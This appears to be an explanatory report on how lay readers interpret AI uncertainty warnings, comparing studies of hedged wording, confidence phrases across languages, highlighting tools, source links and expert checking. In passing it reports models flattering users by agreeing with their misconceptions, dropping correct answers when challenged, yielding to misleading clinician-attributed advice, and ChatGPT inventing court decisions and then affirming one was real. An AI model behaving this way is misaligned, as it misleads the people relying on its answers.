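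The table shows how well the two kinds of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones when 122 of the participants read the models' ordinary explanations.

| AUROC | Model's confidence | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The readers did only slightly better than chance, and they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. This may be partly because the researchers picked questions that covered the whole range of model confidence. As a result, the models were right only 50–63% of the time, which may be less often than people expect from a chatbot.

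The other 179 participants read explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer, evidently because they took length as a sign of knowledge. But they were no better at spotting errors, with an AUROC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 when the model wrote only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

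The wording of the hedge also strongly affected readers' estimates. To test whether hedges that match the model's confidence would help, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match. In this subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones more accurately than with ordinary explanations. This is a simulation, since no participant used a chatbot whose hedges always matched its confidence.

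Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' estimates but not their own answers. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know the right one. On the exam questions, they also had to choose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the answer they had rejected was right 39% of the time.

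### What a first-person hedge changes

In a 2023 experiment with a more encouraging result, Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked (*I'm Not Sure, But…*, 2024). Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight questions. For one group, half of these answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and for another, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

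| Group | Same answer as the AI | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 81% | 64% |
| First-person hedges on half the answers | 75% | 73% |
| Impersonal hedges on half the answers | 78% | 68% |
| No AI answers | 58% | 74% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. The effects of impersonal hedges were smaller and not statistically significant.

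The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The improvement must therefore have come from greater caution in general. In the group with first-person hedges, people were right about as often on answers without a hedge (74%) as on answers with one (76%). Hedges that appeared mainly on wrong answers could well help more.

People who saw no AI answers were about as accurate as the group with first-person hedges. They were faster than the group that saw unhedged answers, taking 1.6 minutes per question instead of 2.1. They also searched the internet far more often (93%, compared with 19% of those who saw unhedged answers). This shows that a ready-made answer can stop people from making a search that would have served them better. It does not show that people should avoid current chatbots, because the fictional AI was deliberately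 wrong half the time.

Hedges can also make people less willing to use a system. On a scale from 1 to 5, willingness fell from 3.25 to 2.91 with first-person hedges. A developer who measures success by how often people return has a reason to remove the hedges.

### The same words, read differently

A hedge can only work as a warning if readers understand it roughly as intended. *Relying on the Unreliable* reports how often people in a trivia task relied on an answer after reading only how it was introduced. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) includes these phrases:

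| Phrase | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm quite sure it's" | 92% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The extremes are clear, but "pretty sure" and "quite sure", which many writers would use interchangeably, are 40 points apart. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 ratings per phrase, so smaller differences may be due to chance.

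Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected five ratings for each of 10,000 hedged sentences written by four chatbots. They kept only the ratings close to those of workers who had consistently followed the instructions, which left 1,622 sentences with at least three ratings. Careless work explains some of this loss, but disagreement about what the hedges meant probably explains some too.

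Language also makes a difference. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited three groups of 45 bilingual people, who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese. Participants saw difficult geography questions and the start of a model's reply, such as "I think it's...", then chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. The researchers separately measured how often GPT-4o was wrong on exam questions when it used a firm phrase.

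| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers relied on a firm phrase | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o was wrong when it used one | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Estimated risk of relying on an error | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |

The last row is the product of the other two. It combines two different sets of questions, so it is better for comparing languages than for predicting how often people will be misled. GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese than in English, but the additional hedges gave Japanese readers little protection, because the same bilingual people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English.

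Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, studied how sure a model seems to native speakers of seven languages. Up to ten people per language read 80 hedged answers and gave a lower and an upper limit for the model's apparent confidence in each. The average gap between the limits was 22 to 29 percentage points, depending on the language, so even a single reader takes a hedge to mean a range of probabilities. Italian and Hindi speakers saw more confidence in the weakest hedges than most other groups, and Japanese speakers saw less in the strongest phrases.

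This seems to conflict with the finding that Japanese readers rely more on firm phrases, but a reader may think that a model sounds only fairly sure and still rely on its answer instead of looking the matter up. The phrases also differed between languages, because GPT-5 mini wrote a separate set for each. Terranova and colleagues excluded people whose ratings of very firm or very weak phrases seemed implausible. This removed careless workers, but it may also have removed some people who understand hedges differently.

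### Numbers, highlights and links

A number is less vague than words, but not everyone understands it. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) cites research showing that people with weak number skills often misread probabilities and that even clinicians struggle with them. The paper tests whether language models can put the numbers into words. Nine models, most of them small, had to choose from fixed lists of phrases such as "unlikely" and "very likely". They usually chose the same phrase when given the same input, but their choices did not reliably follow the size of the numbers, and they did worse still when describing how uncertain a prediction was. Ordinary software with a fixed table of numbers and phrases would avoid this problem, and it could show the reader both the number and the phrase.

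Highlights show users which parts of an answer are doubtful. *U-Lens*, the interface that helped people check long answers faster, marks particular words or passages, ranks them and explains what might be wrong. Its 18 test users, aged 18 to 26, also tried a simpler interface that used the same kind of confidence score but only labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. On average, they spent 1.75 of their five checks on claims without errors when using the simpler interface, compared with 0.13 when using U-Lens.

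U-Lens was much better at directing people to errors than at helping them decide what was true. Participants correctly judged 72.5% of the claims they checked with U-Lens and 62.5% with the simple labels, a difference that was not statistically significant. Even though they could open the relevant Wikipedia page in both cases, and nearly every check concerned a real error, they misjudged more than a quarter of the claims. The study also excluded texts with hardly any errors. With flags that are right only 35% of the time, as in the opening example, readers would waste far more checks on correct claims.

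Links to sources give the reader evidence from outside the model. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested them with 308 people, who answered difficult questions with the help of a fictional model. The researchers varied whether the model's answer was right and whether it came with an explanation or clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones, which is what a warning should achieve.

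Explanations did help in one situation. People relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when it had no explanation. A contradiction is one of the few signs of error that a reader can notice without knowing the subject. However, only three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contained one.

Links help fully only if people open them. In the 2024 experiment on hedges, Kim and colleagues recorded participants clicking a link for about a third of the AI's answers, yet participants said they based their final answer on their own reading of the linked sources about two-thirds of the time. One participant assumed that an answer was right if the link's title agreed with it. In the 2025 experiment, sources also made people more confident in their final answer and less likely to ask a follow-up question.

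The most useful warning for a lay user would probably highlight the doubtful claim and link to the passage that could confirm or refute it. No experiment described here tested exactly this combination. Microsoft's design guide *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* recommends first-person hedges, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises developers to test them with their actual users.

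### What readers make of the unmarked text

Flags on some claims may lead people to trust the others too much, which researchers call the implied truth effect. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) describes a web tool that highlights faulty arguments, and one participant worried that people might assume the rest of the text was fine. In the U-Lens study, a participant said that if an unmarked sentence contained an error, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Another, however, spent extra time checking whether the tool had missed anything.

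These are remarks by individual participants, and neither study measured whether people believed the unmarked text more. There is therefore little evidence here that the effect occurs with chatbot answers. Rathi and colleagues do report a related finding, that people rely even more on plain statements than on statements with a firm phrase such as "I'm certain". A sentence without a hedge may therefore seem reliable just because the model expressed no doubt.

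A reader can justifiably trust unflagged claims somewhat more. In the opening example, a claim has an 85% chance of being true before the software flags anything, and an unflagged claim has a 92% chance. The harm comes when a reader treats 92% as certainty and acts on one of the six errors the software missed. A designer could reduce this risk by stating next to the text how many errors the flags usually miss.

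### How much better do experts do?

None of these experiments showed the same AI errors and warnings to experts and novices, so the evidence on how much expertise helps is indirect. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted self-diagnosis, attributes lay users' disadvantage to their lack of training in interpreting symptoms and weighing possible diagnoses. This leaves them with few independent grounds for checking a recommendation and makes them more easily swayed by it.

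Before building U-Lens, the researchers watched 12 people read AI-written texts and mark whatever they doubted. Readers who knew something about the topic noticed conflicts with what they knew. Those who didn't tended to feel unsure about the whole text and could not say which points to question. Exact dates, names and figures often made readers suspicious, but true statements contain these too.

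*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) reviews similar difficulties in programming and machine learning, where novices struggle to ask good questions, pick out the relevant advice and verify it. It also argues that a model that agrees with whatever the user says harms novices most, because they are more likely to start with a misconception.

Believing that one knows a subject is not enough to judge an AI system's answers about it. Steyvers and colleagues asked participants how well they would do on each topic and compared those who expected to get more than half the questions right with the rest. For GPT-3.5's answers, the two groups had AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.58, with no evidence of a real difference. But these participants were members of the public rating their own knowledge, so the result is weak evidence about trained specialists.

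*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) examines how specialists judged answers about papers they had written. One answer described how engineers tested an array of 185 microphones before use. A model developer noted only that the answer lacked detail and left out crucial information. A scientist who knew the work saw that it omitted the main initial test and put events in the wrong order. This is a single example, but it shows how an expert can identify an error that a layperson would at best notice as vagueness.

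Experts also miss errors. The researchers used what they had learned to make a checklist of 20 types of error, which they tried with ten more scientists. The checklist appeared to help these scientists find subtle inventions and citation errors that they had overlooked at first, even though the answers were about their own papers. The expert in the opening table, who sorts all 26 flagged claims perfectly, is therefore an ideal case.

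### Opening the source

The New York case *Mata v. Avianca* shows which parts of a check require expertise. In 2023, a lawyer included judicial opinions invented by ChatGPT in a brief presented in court, as Kim and colleagues recall in their study of hedges. Tao and colleagues note that this led to professional sanctions. The lawyer who did the research had asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions was real, and it said yes. The airline's lawyers searched for the decisions and could not find them.

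Checking a legal citation takes two steps. The first is to look up the case name and reference number in a court database or a law library and compare the court, date and parties. If the case is invented, the search will find nothing or lead to a different case. This step needs access and patience but little legal knowledge, and it would have exposed the invented cases. The second step, which is hard without legal training, is to read the decision, see whether it supports the argument and check whether a later court has overturned it.

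The same applies to medical papers, statistics and news reports. A lay user can usually find out whether a source exists and often whether it contains a particular figure or quotation. It is harder to tell whether a study of young men applies to an elderly woman, or whether other studies contradict it. Opening the source will therefore reveal invented references and many copying errors, but not errors in the source itself or misinterpretations by the model that a layperson can't recognize. If the answer gives no source, the user has to find one, and a search phrased in the model's own words may lead to pages that repeat the same mistake.

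### Asking again in a fresh session

A user can also repeat the question in a new conversation. This is better than asking "Are you sure?", which made some models abandon correct answers. The new question should not mention the first answer or the user's own guess. For example, "What is the usual adult dose of this medicine?" is neutral, but "Is the usual dose 50 mg?" invites the model to agree.

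*ROUNDS* (2026) tested models with misleading advice about a diagnosis, attributed either to a clinician or to a layperson. On one set of skin conditions, the models' average final accuracy was 34% when the wrong advice seemed to come from a clinician and 61% when it seemed to come from a layperson. Specialised medical models were also misled. A user who writes "my doctor thinks it's eczema" may therefore get agreement that adds no evidence for the diagnosis.

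If the second answer differs from the first, the user knows that at least one is wrong or that the question is ambiguous, but not which answer to believe. If the answers agree, the model may have repeated its error. This is especially likely for the six unflagged errors if the software chose its flags by comparing repeated answers.

A user has a better chance of exposing such errors by asking a model from another company, though that model may make the same ones. Several participants in the U-Lens study were wary of asking the original model again, and one expected it to "force an explanation that it is correct".

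### Asking a qualified person

A doctor, lawyer or pharmacist can supply the knowledge the user lacks and may see that the question itself was wrong. They can also ask about circumstances the user never mentioned to the chatbot, such as another illness or a deadline. But they can only correct the claims they hear about. If a patient brings only the 26 flagged claims to an appointment, the doctor won't hear about the six unflagged errors. If the patient also describes the original problem, the doctor may notice what the chatbot missed.

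Professionals also disagree about which errors matter. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), researchers planted errors in medical answers, and 12 reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist) judged whether each error would change a diagnosis or treatment. Two reviewers judged each of 117 errors and agreed on 69%. Agreement rose to 84% when the researchers left out four types of error, including invented evidence and overconfidence. These errors may affect how much a reader trusts a claim without changing the treatment.

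There was strong agreement that wrong doses could change a diagnosis or treatment. So someone who has only a few minutes with a pharmacist should probably ask about the doses first, even if the software has flagged other claims as more doubtful.

### Do warnings help users or shift the burden to them?

Warnings can help a user with limited time check the claims where errors are most common. In the opening example, checking ten flagged claims would find about 3.5 errors, compared with 1.5 for ten claims chosen at random. Without warnings, the same 15 errors would be there, but the user wouldn't know which claims to check first. The experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that even badly placed hedges can make people less likely to accept wrong answers.

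The opposing view is that a warning leaves the hardest part of the work to the person least able to do it. Participants in the U-Lens study took an average of 2.7 minutes per check with the better interface and 3.5 minutes with the simpler one. At that pace, checking 26 flagged claims would take about 70 to 90 minutes, and many of the verdicts would still be wrong. A doctor could probably dismiss some of the flags at a glance. The company can say that it warned the user, although it could often have looked up the claim itself with less effort.

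Differences in design explain much of why the two main experiments on hedges seem to support opposite sides. Kim and colleagues let people search the internet and asked yes-or-no questions, so anyone who rejected a wrong answer chose the right one. Steyvers and colleagues told people to rely on their own knowledge and the model's response, and used exam questions with four options, so rejecting a wrong answer still left three to choose from. Doubt improved people's answers in the first experiment, where they had a way to act on it, but not in the second.

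Warnings help lay users most when a check is easy and the result is clear, as with a date, a quotation or the existence of a court case. They help much less when interpreting the result takes professional judgement. When the system flags a claim about a drug interaction, it should do more than highlight the sentence. It could look up the interaction in an official database, show the relevant passage and tell the user to ask a pharmacist before changing any medication.
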